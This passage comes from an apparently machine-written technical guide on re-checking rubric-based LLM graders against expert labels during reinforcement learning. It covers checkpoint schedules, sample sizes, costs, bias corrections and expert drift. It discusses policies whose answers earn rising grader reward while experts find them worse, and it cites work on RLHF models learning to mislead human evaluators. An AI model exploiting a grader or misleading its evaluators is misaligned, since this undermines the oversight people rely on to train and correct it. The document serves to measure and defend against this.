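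Answers to the same prompt are related too. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to one problem, which would mean the eight provide about as much information as 1.7 independent answers. The difficulty of the problems may explain part of that correlation. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent figure for a rubric grader compared with experts.

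The usual remedy is to resample whole prompts:

1. Draw as many prompts as the study has, at random and with replacement, and keep every answer and verdict that belongs to each one.
2. Recalculate the statistic.
3. Repeat about 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the intervals for their larger policies this way, from 300 prompts. In a test for a change between two checkpoints, each draw should take the same prompts from both and record the difference. Prompts that are hard to grade then affect both checkpoints equally, so the interval for the change is usually narrower.

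The false pass rate gets noisy late in training because it depends only on the criteria that experts fail. In the first example, 700 criteria fail at the start, and the 95% interval around 20% runs from 17% to 23% if the verdicts are independent. At a pass rate of 95%, only 50 fail, and the interval runs from 11% to 33%. If those 50 came mostly from a few hard prompts and carried only as much information as 25 independent verdicts, the interval would run from 9% to 39%. J and balanced accuracy are also noisy, because they give the 50 failing criteria as much weight as the 950 passing ones. Raw agreement looks steadier only because the 50 failing criteria hardly affect it.

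Agreement between experts limits how well any grader can score. Reese and colleagues' best grader scored 0.75, which looks close to the 0.80 agreement between the two experts. The comparison slightly favors the grader, because it was scored against a consensus the experts reached by discussing their disagreements, which is probably more reliable than either expert alone.

### Comparing each prompt with itself

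Mahmoud and colleagues ran into a further problem when they asked whether answers that met more criteria also contained more false claims. They first pooled all prompts and checkpoints. The two seemed unrelated, or answers that met more criteria even seemed to have fewer false claims. But hard prompts produce answers that meet few criteria and contain many errors, and that difference between prompts hid what training was doing. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An illustration with two prompts:

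| | Criteria met | False claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy prompt, early | 80% | 1 |
| Easy prompt, late | 90% | 2 |
| Hard prompt, early | 20% | 5 |
| Hard prompt, late | 30% | 6 |

Across the four rows, answers that meet more criteria have fewer false claims. Yet on each prompt, training raised both numbers.

The correction is to subtract each prompt's own average over the checkpoints:

$$\tilde{x}_{i,t} = x_{i,t} - \bar{x}_i$$

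Here $x_{i,t}$ is the value for prompt $i$ at checkpoint $t$. The easy prompt's criteria become −5 and +5 points, and its false claims become −0.5 and +0.5. The hard prompt gives the same values, so only the change over training is left. After this correction, on 200 prompts at 8 checkpoints, with models judging the criteria, the share of criteria met had a correlation of 0.18 with the number of false claims, 0.42 with the total number of claims, and −0.03 with the proportion that were false. The outputs contained more claims as training went on, and therefore more false ones, at about the same rate per claim.

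The same trap exists for the false pass rate. Suppose some prompts are easy to grade and others hard.

| | Failed criteria, early | False pass rate, early | Failed criteria, late | False pass rate, late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to grade | 100 | 10% | 80 | 15% |
| Hard to grade | 300 | 50% | 20 | 60% |
| All prompts | 400 | 40% | 100 | 24% |

The grader gets worse on both kinds of prompt, but its overall error rate drops from 40% to 24% because most of the remaining failures are on prompts that are easy to grade. Applying the early mix of failures (a quarter easy, three quarters hard) to the late error rates gives 49%, which correctly shows an increase from 40%.

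A similar subtraction shows whether the grader correctly ranks the answers within a GRPO group. Developers take several answers to one prompt at one checkpoint, subtract the prompt's average grader score from each grader score, do the same with the expert scores, and correlate the two sets of differences.

### A minimum report for each checkpoint

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates, or J and its margin of error, on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. If a rubric grader's reward may have to be stopped partway through training, the same figures are needed at every checkpoint that experts grade. The table shows an example report with illustrative numbers based on the worse grader above. Its intervals account for clustering by halving the effective sample size.

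| | Step 0 | Step 400 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts and criteria judged | 87 and 1,000 | 87 and 1,000 |
| Both pass / wrong pass / wrong fail / both fail | 270 / 140 / 30 / 560 | 810 / 50 / 90 / 50 |
| Expert pass rate and grader pass rate | 30% and 41% | 90% and 86% |
| False pass rate, with 95% interval | 20% (16–25%) | 50% (37–63%) |
| False pass rate weighted by points | 22% | 58% |
| False pass rate at step 0's mix of prompts | 20% | 47% |
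| False fail rate, with 95% interval | 10% (6–16%) | 10% (8–13%) |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Second expert's false pass rate against the first | 12% | 20% |
| Further criteria with no usable grader verdict | 4 | 11 |

Readers can calculate any other agreement statistic, including kappa, from the four counts. The last row matters because graders sometimes return no usable verdict, and the missing verdicts may not be typical. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison with science experts, Claude Opus 4.6 has results for 2,968 criteria and GPT-5.4 has results for 3,170.

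In this example the false pass rate has more than doubled, and the two intervals don't overlap. A shift towards harder prompts explains little of the rise, since the rate is still 47% at the original mix of prompts. The second expert's rate rose by only 8 points, so ambiguous criteria and experts' mistakes probably don't explain most of it either. The remaining explanation is that the grader has become worse at recognising this policy's failures, even though its raw agreement with experts rose from 83% to 86%.

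## Choosing checkpoints and answers to re-grade, and what the labels cost

The example report above uses 1,000 expert verdicts per checkpoint. Few teams could pay for that every 20 steps, so most have to decide which checkpoints to sample, and which answers and how many from each the experts will grade.

### How often to check

The published intervals between checks come from studies that used reference graders, which are cheap enough to run often. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained one policy to write short stories and another to plan alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for the expert and checked the policies every 50 to 100 steps.

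| Study | Steps between checks | Answers per check | Peak of the reference score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yang and colleagues | 20 | 1,000 medical or 368 science | Near step 240 in medicine, 200 in science |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, panel (medicine, weak grader) | 25 | 300 | Step 250 for the 7B policy, 200 for 14B, 400 for 32B |
| Mahmoud and colleagues, HealthBench | 50 | 1,000 | Step 200 with the weak grader, 350 with the strong one |
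| Ye and Benton | 50–100 | 100 in runs checked every 50 steps | Within a few hundred steps |

Checkpoint intervals given in steps are hard to compare across runs because the amount of training per step varies. According to the reported settings, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs used about 130 prompts per step, while Yang and colleagues' science run used about 64, at a quarter of the learning rate. Twenty-five steps of the medical runs is therefore much more training than 20 steps of the science run, and a team that borrows an interval should at least convert it into prompts.

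No fixed number of checkpoints is enough, because the turning point varies. Mahmoud and colleagues' three policies had the same prompts, grader and main settings. The 14B policy peaked at step 200, while the 32B policy was still at its best when its run ended at step 400. Ye and Benton found that the turning point can differ a lot between runs, and that runs on identical data vary with the random seed alone.

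The speed of the decline also varies. In Yang and colleagues' science run, the reference score fell about 5 points per 100 steps after its peak. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, it fell 20 points in the first 50 steps. Checking every 100 steps would catch the first decline early but the second far too late.

### Even spacing and triggers

Spacing the checkpoints evenly is simple and can catch problems that nobody anticipated. The alternative is to check whenever an easily measured signal has moved by a set amount. The three obvious signals are the training reward, answer length and the policy's distance from its starting point.

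A reward trigger might start a check each time the average reward rises by 0.05. This works early in a run but fails once the reward nears its ceiling. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the training reward averaged 98% over steps 400 to 600, which left it almost no room to rise. The trigger would not have started a check during those steps, even though the reference score was falling.

Length has a similar ceiling, since every answer late in the science run had reached the limit. Length also gives false alarms. In Mahmoud and colleagues' science runs, answers grew to 2.4 times their original length under the weak grader, but they also grew to 1.6 times under the strong one, where the panel found no growing problem.

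The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(t) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_t}\left[\log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\right],$$

which compares how probable the current policy $\pi_t$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$ find the current policy's answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton plotted their rise-then-fall curves against the square root of this distance instead of the step count. Many training set-ups calculate it anyway, to penalise policies that move too far. But distance doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, and some bad changes are short moves. A policy that already opens half its answers with "Certainly" can learn to open all of them that way at very little distance.

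Mahmoud and colleagues offer a fourth signal, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers to each of 300 questions, and measure how much the probability the policy assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

This signal needs no grader. Its correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97 in each of the four main runs. Its best value came within 100 steps of the panel's peak in every run, whereas the training reward peaked at or near the end. The comparison was with a panel of models, so the signal could miss the same problems the panel misses. That matters less here because the signal is used only to decide when experts should look, not to reach a verdict.

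No published study seems to have compared these triggers. Since each can fail to fire during a decline, it is sensible to check whenever any of them fires or a maximum interval has passed since the last check.

### A coarse pass, then a fine one

Storage is cheap compared with expert time, so a team can save many checkpoints and have experts grade only a few. For a run of 600 steps:

1. Save a checkpoint every 25 steps, which gives 25 including the base model.
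2. Have experts grade answers from steps 0, 150, 300, 450 and 600.
3. If the false pass rate jumps between two of these, say 150 and 300, grade step 225 next. Keep halving the interval until it is down to 25 steps.
4. Grade a new batch of answers from the checkpoints on either side of the jump, to confirm it.

Step 3 takes at most three more checkpoints, so experts grade outputs from at most 8 of the 25 checkpoints to locate the turn. A trigger can shorten the search further by providing a likely starting point.

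Halving assumes that the false pass rate rises once and stays up. It would miss a brief rise and recovery between two coarse checkpoints, and a noisy result can send the search into the wrong half. Each extra checkpoint therefore needs as many labels as a coarse one. Experts may also grade the extra answers weeks later, which is one reason to include anchor responses.

### Which prompts to use

Mahmoud and colleagues gave every checkpoint the same prompts, so a change in the results couldn't come from an easier or harder set. Reusing prompts also saves labels. If a prompt's results at two checkpoints have correlation $r$, reuse multiplies the variance of the difference between checkpoints by $1-r$, compared with using separate prompts. At a correlation of 0.5, 100 shared prompts are as informative as 200 separate ones per checkpoint. Reuse is also necessary for identifying newly credited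 criteria, because a criterion only counts as newly credited if the grader also judged it on the same prompt at the previous checkpoint.

The prompts have to be ones the policy doesn't train on, and overlap is easy to miss. Yang and colleagues' training data came partly from ResearchQA, and they found that only 368 of the 703 prompts in ResearchQA's validation set never occurred in training. They reported results on those 368. On the full set, the trends were the same but slightly weaker.

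A fixed set of prompts also becomes less reliable over time. If developers use it to repair the grader or choose a checkpoint, their results on it will tend to look too good. Experts who see the same question repeatedly may remember their earlier verdicts. A policy may also learn a shortcut that works only on kinds of prompts the set doesn't contain. A team could keep most prompts fixed, add a smaller batch of new ones at each checkpoint, and report results for the two groups separately.

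Some answers should also come from the current training batch, because the grader's errors on those answers directly affect training. Late in Yang and colleagues' medical run, the grader's average score was 98% on training prompts but only 72% on HealthBench-Hard. The two sets use different rubrics, so familiarity with the training prompts doesn't explain the whole gap, but the grader's error rates on one set may not hold on the other.

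### Which answers and criteria to oversample

Random sampling spends most expert time on verdicts that nobody doubts. Three groups deserve more attention:

- **High-reward answers.** Training reinforces these, so a wrong pass here does the most harm.
- **Newly credited criteria.** With the weak grader in medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues' panel rejected 39% to 65% of new credit.
- **Criteria on which two model graders differ.** At least one of the two is wrong.

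Oversampling makes the raw error rate too high, because the sample now contains too many hard cases. Inverse-probability weights correct for this. If a criterion had a 10% chance of selection, it stands for ten criteria, and if it had a 50% chance, it stands for two. The estimated false pass rate is

$$\hat f = \frac{\sum_i W_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i F_i/\pi_i},$$

where the sums run over the criteria experts judged and $\pi_i$ is the chance of selecting criterion $i$. $F_i$ is 1 if the expert fails the criterion, and $W_i$ is 1 if the expert fails it and the training grader passed it. An illustration with 2,000 criteria from one checkpoint:

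| | Graders agree | Graders differ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria | 1,700 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Chance of selection | 10% | 50% | |
| Judged by experts | 170 | 150 | 320 |
| Experts fail | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Experts fail, training grader passes | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Weighted count of fails | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| Weighted count of wrong passes | 100 | 120 | 220 |

The raw rate is 70/150, or 47%, and the weighted rate is 220/700, or 31%. Nearly half of the estimated wrong passes are on criteria where the two graders agree. A team that sent experts only the disagreements would miss all of these wrong passes, so every criterion needs some chance of selection.

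Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculated how much uneven sampling reduces the number of human reviews needed to estimate an average human rating. If model ratings explain 80% of the variation in human ratings on one type of item and 10% on another, giving the second type a larger share of the reviews cuts the total needed by up to 12.9%. If the figures are 60% and 30%, the reduction is only about 2%. Oversampling can help more when estimating the false pass rate, because that rate depends only on criteria that experts fail, which can be rare.

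In a related experiment, Ye and Benton rewrote the training grader's prompt using feedback on answers where the grader disagreed with the stand-in expert, or where its own repeated scores varied most. The new prompts were no better than those written from random answers. But Ye and Benton were trying to improve the grader, and a sample that doesn't help with that can still be an efficient way to measure its errors.

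### How many criteria experts must judge

Suppose a team wants to detect a rise in the false pass rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of failed criteria needed at each checkpoint:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. The constant 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real rise.

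| Rise in false pass rate | Failed criteria needed | Random criteria if half fail | Random criteria if 10% fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% to 15% | 686 | 1,372 | 6,860 |
| 10% to 20% | 199 | 398 | 1,990 |
| 10% to 30% | 62 | 124 | 620 |
| 20% to 50% | 39 | 78 | 390 |

Experts must find about 200 failed criteria at each checkpoint to detect a doubling from 10% to 20%. Late in a successful run, when only 10% of criteria fail, they must judge about 2,000 randomly sampled criteria to find that many.

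These figures assume independent verdicts. With ten criteria per answer and a correlation of 0.2 between verdicts on the same answer, the design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$, which raises the requirement from 2,000 criteria to 5,600, or 560 answers. That is close to the worst case, in which a few answers fail every criterion. If failures are spread evenly, most answers with a failure have only one or two, and the design effect for the false pass rate is about 1.2, so about 2,400 criteria, or 240 answers, are needed. A small pilot would show which case is closer to the real data.

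Comparing several checkpoints with the baseline also raises the risk of a false alarm. If four later checkpoints are each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 19%. Testing each at 1.25% keeps that chance to at most 5%, but increases the number of failed criteria needed from about 200 to about 280.

Two measures reduce the number of criteria experts have to judge. One is to use a strict second grader to flag likely failures. Suppose 10% of criteria fail, and the second grader flags 20% of all criteria, including four-fifths of the failures. Experts would then find about 200 failures by judging 500 flagged criteria, compared with 2,000 criteria chosen at random. The actual saving is smaller, because experts still have to judge some unflagged criteria to find failures the second grader missed.

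Another way to save expert time is to judge fewer criteria per answer. Yang and colleagues' medical training rubrics average about 30 criteria, and some have as many as 67. If verdicts on the same answer have a correlation of 0.2, judging all 30 criteria provides about as much information as 4.4 independent verdicts, and judging a random 10 provides about as much as 3.6. Experts can use the time saved to judge more answers.

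A drop in average quality takes fewer answers to detect than a change in error rates. Ye and Benton used 100 answers per check to see whether the stand-in expert's average score had fallen, but they needed on the order of 1,000 to cleanly measure the correlation between the expert's scores and the training grader's.

### What expert labels cost

The cost of a study is a simple product:

$$\text{cost} = \text{checkpoints} \times \text{answers} \times \text{experts per answer} \times \text{time per grading} \times \text{hourly pay}$$

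Five checkpoints with 100 answers each and two experts per answer make 1,000 gradings. At 10 minutes each, they take 167 hours, which costs $25,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. If each answer has ten criteria and 10% of them fail, each checkpoint yields about 100 failed criteria. That is enough to detect a rise from 10% to 25%, but not a rise from 10% to 20%.

Published figures for time and pay vary widely. The closest match to rubric re-grading is *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 practising lawyers scored legal documents against rubrics. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) employed contractors with degrees in the subject of the documents they graded, and *KoBLEX* (2025) paid legal experts to revise and evaluate questions and answers about Korean law. In *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), research assistants and professional annotators applied a rubric to explanations.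 *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) timed non-experts as they scored school essays and answers about biology.

| Study | Graders | Time per item | Hourly rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *JudgmentBench* | Lawyers | 4.7 minutes (median) | $125 or $1,000 (estimated value) |
| *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* | Contractors with relevant degrees | Not stated | $35 |
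| *KoBLEX* | Legal experts | About 1.9 minutes (estimate) | About $30 |
| *Rubrik's Cube* | Research assistants and annotators | At most 5 minutes | £22.59 |
| Dev and colleagues | Non-experts | 6.4 minutes (essays), 5 minutes (biology) | $60 |

At the lawyers' median time, the same 1,000 gradings would cost about $10,000 at $125 an hour and $79,000 at $1,000 an hour. *JudgmentBench* assumes the higher rate for lawyers at large firms, who worked for free. At 10 minutes per grading and $35 an hour, the gradings would cost about $5,800. The hourly rate is therefore the largest uncertainty in the budget.

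A budget based on median grading times will be too low, because some gradings take much longer than most. The lawyers also compared pairs of documents, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per pair. Half of their judgments were comparisons and half were gradings, so averaging the two medians gives about 3.3 minutes per judgment, but the recorded average was 4.8. Long rubrics also add time. For *ProfBench* (2025), professionals judged each answer on 15 to 60 criteria and briefly justified every verdict. They were often paid more than the normal hourly rate in their field.

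Pairwise comparison takes less than half as long as a coarse pass, and in *JudgmentBench* it recovered the intended order of quality far better than rubric scores did. But it produces no verdicts on criteria, so it can't measure the grader's false pass rate. *JudgmentBench* also estimates that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for better documents was associated with length. Training tends to make answers longer, so experts might prefer later checkpoints partly for their length.

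Model graders cost about a thousandth as much as experts. Yang and colleagues list their reference grader at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and their training grader at $0.15 and $0.60. A grading that uses 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost 2.4 cents with the reference grader and 0.1 cents with the training grader, compared with $25 for an expert in the example above. Dev and colleagues measured a similar ratio when grading 47 essays, which cost $300 with a person and $0.19 with GPT-4.1.

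Expert labels can cost more than the training run being checked. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each 7B policy on 16 H100 processors for about a day and a half, or 576 processor-hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $1,700, while expert labels for one checkpoint in the example cost $5,000. For a run this small, it makes sense to let training finish and have experts grade saved checkpoints afterwards. An early expert check makes more sense when a run costs millions, because it adds little to the total and could prevent a much larger loss.

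### Correcting many model grades with a few expert labels

A small expert sample gives an unbiased but noisy estimate, and a large set of model grades gives a precise but biased one, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the two. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes a later version, PPI++, as

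$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{expert}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}} - \hat p_{\text{expert}}).$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the estimated expert pass rate and $\bar Y_{\text{expert}}$ is the pass rate among criteria the experts judged. The grader's pass rate is $\hat p_{\text{expert}}$ on those criteria and $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ on a large set that only the grader judged. The factor $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the model grades and is chosen to minimise the variance of $\hat\theta$.

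Suppose experts judge 200 criteria from step 400 and pass 110, or 55%. The grader passes 150 of these, or 75%, including 44 that the experts fail. It also passes 80% of 5,000 further criteria from that checkpoint. The expert sample was apparently a little harder than average, so the estimate of the expert pass rate should move up. The best $\lambda$ is 0.60, which gives 0.55 + 0.60 × (0.80 − 0.75) = 0.58.

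If verdicts are independent, the 95% margin of error shrinks from 6.9 points with the expert labels alone to 5.8, so 200 expert labels give the precision of about 280. The gain is modest because this grader wrongly passes 49% of the criteria that experts fail. *The RAT* (2026) reports the same problem with GPT-4o-mini as a judge of question-answering systems. The model's false pass rate was so high that large numbers of its labels couldn't replace a modest number of human ones.

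Under Kim's formula, a team needs at least $n^*(1-R^2)$ expert labels to match the precision of $n^*$ expert labels alone, however many model grades it adds. Here $R^2$ is the share of variation in expert verdicts that the grader's verdicts explain, which for met-or-not verdicts is the square of the Matthews coefficient. At an $R^2$ of 0.70, 65 expert labels among 2,000 model grades give the same precision as 200 expert labels alone.

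Few rubric graders are likely to be that good. When experts pass half the criteria, the unchanged grader in the previous section has an $R^2$ of 0.49 and would require about 106 expert labels. When they pass 95%, its $R^2$ is 0.20 and it would require about 163. So model grades save fewer expert labels as the policy improves, even if the grader's error rates stay the same.

The same method can estimate the false pass rate, but it needs a second grader, because you can't tell from the training grader's verdicts which of its own passes are wrong. A reference grader can supply the predictions. Suppose it classes 30% of the 5,000 criteria as wrong passes by the training grader, and 28% of the 200 that experts judged. The experts found wrong passes on 44 of those 200, or 22%. With $\lambda$ set to 1 for simplicity, the corrected share is 22 + (30 − 28) = 24%. If the same correction puts the share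 of criteria that experts would fail at 47%, the false pass rate is 24/47, or 51%. This is a good use for reference graders because the expert labels correct their average error, so readers don't have to assume it is zero.

The formula above assumes that experts label a random sample. If a team oversamples some criteria, Kim's version divides each correction by its chance of selection. This version stays valid even when the model grades are poor, because the team set those chances itself. Labels chosen in response to earlier results, as in the fine pass described above, need more care. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on these methods assumes a sampling plan fixed in advance, although recent extensions allow adaptive collection.

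#### Why each checkpoint needs its own correction

It is tempting to measure the grader's error rates once, at step 0, and use them to correct its scores for the rest of the run. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, borrowed from medical testing, does this by solving the earlier formula for the expert pass rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{grader's pass rate} - f}{J}$$

In the earlier example with doctors as the experts, the grader passes 71% of criteria at step 400 and the doctors pass 52%. Correcting the grader's pass rate with its error rates from step 0 gives (0.71 − 0.18)/0.77, or 69%, which removes only 2 of the 19 points of inflation. The correction fails because it assumes the grader's error rates haven't changed since step 0, which is what re-validation is supposed to test.

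Fiedler shows that a shared correction can reverse a comparison. The study compares two models on biology questions with known answers, so it needs no experts to label them. One of the graders had a $J$ of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. A correction shared between the models ranked the more accurate one lower, with high confidence. In simulations with a $J$ of 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, the shared correction was further from the truth than the uncorrected scores. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, stayed close to the truth.

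Fiedler would allow a shared correction only if the two values of $J$ are close, and warns that an interval for their difference that includes zero isn't enough to show that they are. Successive checkpoints could pass such a test early in a run, when the policy has barely changed. But the test requires expert labels on outputs from both checkpoints, which is most of the expense that sharing was meant to avoid.

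## Keeping expert standards constant across checkpoints

Expert labels from different checkpoints are comparable only if the experts apply the same standard each time. Grading a run as it happens can take weeks, and experts may become stricter or more lenient in that time. The grader then seems to get worse or better even though it is frozen.

Suppose experts and a grader judge 1,000 criteria. The experts pass 500, and the grader makes 100 wrong passes and 50 wrong fails, so agreement is 85% and the false pass rate is 20%. A month later, the experts grade the same answers more strictly and fail 100 of the criteria that both had passed. Agreement drops to 75% and the false pass rate rises to 33%, though the grader's judgments are the same. If the experts become more lenient instead, they accept the same weak answers as the grader, which raises agreement, lowers the false pass rate, and can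 hide a real decline in the grader.

### How far experts' standards move

*Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process* (Quellmalz, 1980) distinguishes gradual drift within a scoring session from differences between sessions. Both can affect re-validation, especially if experts grade each checkpoint in a separate session.

A medical school exam provides good evidence of drift within a session. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, analysed the scores examiners gave to recorded student performances shown between live ones. Some examiners saw a given recording early in the session and others late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the average score was 19.9 early and 18.6 late. The recordings were identical, so the examiners must have become stricter.

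Nobody can assume in advance whether experts will become stricter or more lenient. Yeates and colleagues cite one exam where scores rose by 0.88% per station during the session and another where they fell by 0.14% per station. Both exams used only live students, so the trends may partly reflect changes in the students.

An annotator's standards can also change suddenly from one day to another. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators judged whether passages from research papers were annoying. One labelled 5.6% of the passages from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Annoyance is more subjective than most rubric criteria, and part of the increase could be chance.

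Over longer periods, a rater's past severity is a poor predictor of their future severity. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that their individual characteristics were not stable. *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* tested corrections for rater severity in a US medical licensing exam. The corrections became much less useful over a few months, and some became counterproductive. A team therefore can't measure each expert's severity once, at step 0, and use that measurement to correct their scores throughout a long run.

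Drift is sometimes small. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* estimated that drift changed students' scores by less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. But Measurement Inc. is a scoring company studying its own business, and individual changes can cancel out in a large programme. They are much less likely to do so in a re-validation study with three or four experts.

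### Neighbouring answers, remembered prompts and displayed verdicts

Experts may also judge an answer against the one before it. In three experiments reviewed by Yeates and colleagues, examiners marked a performance down after a good one and up after a poor one, typically by about 0.6 standard deviations. Yeates and colleagues found no such effect in their own exam, and suggest detailed task instructions may be one reason. This is encouraging for rubric grading, where each criterion states what to look for.

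An item's position in the grading sequence also affects its score. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment in which 240 workers scored five items, covering all 120 possible orders. Workers gave good and poor items more similar scores at the start of a sequence than at the end, perhaps because they were saving the extreme scores for later. Starting each session with a few practice answers that don't count towards the results should reduce this problem.

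These effects are most damaging when experts grade one checkpoint at a time. If every answer in a batch comes from an improved policy, experts may raise their expectations and understate the improvement. Mixing checkpoints in random order surrounds each answer with a similar mix of answers, on average. Teams should also record the order in which each expert graded. Statistical models such as the *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) can then estimate how much the quality of one answer affects how severely an expert grades the next.

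When prompts are reused, experts may remember them. An expert who has already looked up the correct sodium bicarbonate dose, for example, may spot a wrong one faster the second time. For this reason, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, let no evaluator see a question twice when they compared answers from before and after training. Teams can follow this rule and still use the same prompts at every checkpoint by rotating the experts, as in the plan below, where the letters stand for five experts.

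| | Step 0 | Step 150 | Step 300 | Step 450 | Step 600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts 1–20 | A | B | C | D | E |
| Prompts 21–40 | B | C | D | E | A |
| Prompts 41–60 | C | D | E | A | B |
| Prompts 61–80 | D | E | A | B | C |
| Prompts 81–100 | E | A | B | C | D |

Each expert sees each prompt once and grades 20 answers from every checkpoint, so a consistently strict expert affects all checkpoints equally. If two experts must grade every answer, the same rule requires at least ten experts. Smaller teams will have to repeat some prompts and should leave as much time as possible between repeats.

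Showing people a model's verdict has the largest measured effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowdworkers to assign themes to excerpts from community conversations, with five people labelling each excerpt. The majority decisions of unaided crowdworkers matched 40% of GPT-4's labels. Agreement was 81 to 87% when other crowdworkers saw those labels as suggestions, whether or not they were told the suggestions came from AI.

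GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 only because its labels had influenced the people checking them. The share of its labels that all five people chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, so checking whether experts agree wouldn't reveal the problem. Showing people these labels didn't save time either. Schroeder and colleagues point out that specialists might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers did. But if experts are influenced at all, showing them the grader's verdicts would hide errors that re-validation is meant to find.

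### Grading during the run or after it

A team can have experts grade each checkpoint as soon as the run reaches it. This gives results in time to stop the run, but each checkpoint is then graded on a different date. If agreement falls between March and April, the cause could equally be the new answers or a change in the experts' standards, and the team can't tell which from the verdicts alone.

Alternatively, experts can grade all the answers together in random order after training. Their standards may still drift during the grading, but random order spreads the drift evenly over the groups being compared, as *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* points out for its own labels. The comparison between checkpoints is then much more reliable than the absolute error rates. The results arrive too late to stop a bad run, so this schedule suits cheap runs better than expensive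 ones.

A hybrid gives an early warning and a later check on it. With five checkpoints and 100 answers from each:

1. At step 0, have experts grade 70 randomly chosen answers and put the other 30 aside ungraded.
2. At each later checkpoint, do the same with the new answers, and mix in 30 of the answers that experts graded at step 0. These are the anchor responses.
3. Use the results, corrected with the anchors, to decide whether the run needs attention.
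4. When the run ends, have the same experts grade all the answers put aside, in random order and over a few days.

This takes 620 gradings, compared with 500 for either simple schedule. If a result during the run looks bad, the team can do the last step immediately with the answers collected so far, which takes days instead of weeks. The held-back sample is small, so the team can use it to confirm a large decline but not a slight one.

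### Anchor responses

Exam boards also regrade old answers, which they call trend scoring. In *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, for instance, raters rescored first-year exam answers in the second year, and the study used the new scores to put both years on one scale.

Suppose agreement with the grader changes as follows over a run:

| | Step 0 | Step 400 | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
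| Answers from that step | 88% | 74% | 14 points |
| The same step-0 answers, graded again | 88% | 83% | 5 points |
| Difference | | | 9 points |

The anchors haven't changed and the team reuses the grader's stored verdicts on them, so the 5-point fall must come from the experts, apart from chance. If the same drift lowered agreement on the new answers by 5 points, the other 9 of the 14 points come from the grader performing worse on those answers. The same subtraction works for the false pass rate.

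The correction adds noise. Suppose experts judge 1,000 criteria on new answers at each step and 300 on anchors, and the second grading turns agreement into disagreement, or the reverse, on 15% of the anchor criteria. If verdicts are independent, the margin of error on the 9 points is about ±5.5 points, and more than half of the variance comes from the anchors. If the true drift is small, correcting with only a few anchors can therefore make the estimate less accurate than leaving it uncorrected.

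#### Choosing anchors without creating false drift

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, warn that choosing old answers by their old scores can create apparent drift in either direction. Choosing equal numbers of passed and failed criteria as anchors carries this risk.

An expert whose standard never changes can seem to become more lenient when a team asks for a second grading. If the expert gets a random 10% of verdicts wrong and 80% of the criteria are truly met, the expert passes 74%. About 31% of the fails are mistakes, compared with only 3% of the passes. If the team picks 50 passed and 50 failed criteria for the second grading, the expert now passes about 61 of the 100, because most of the mistaken fails turn into passes.

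Choosing anchor answers at random avoids the selection effect that comes from choosing them by score. A team that needs a particular mix of passes and fails can use Donoghue and Sgammato's solution, which requires a second set of scores from the first occasion. They take the answers that received a given score from the first rater and compare the second rater's original scores with the later rescores. The selection affects both sets of scores in the same way, so any remaining difference indicates drift. In their simulations, only methods that accounted for the selection worked.

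#### When drift affects new answers differently

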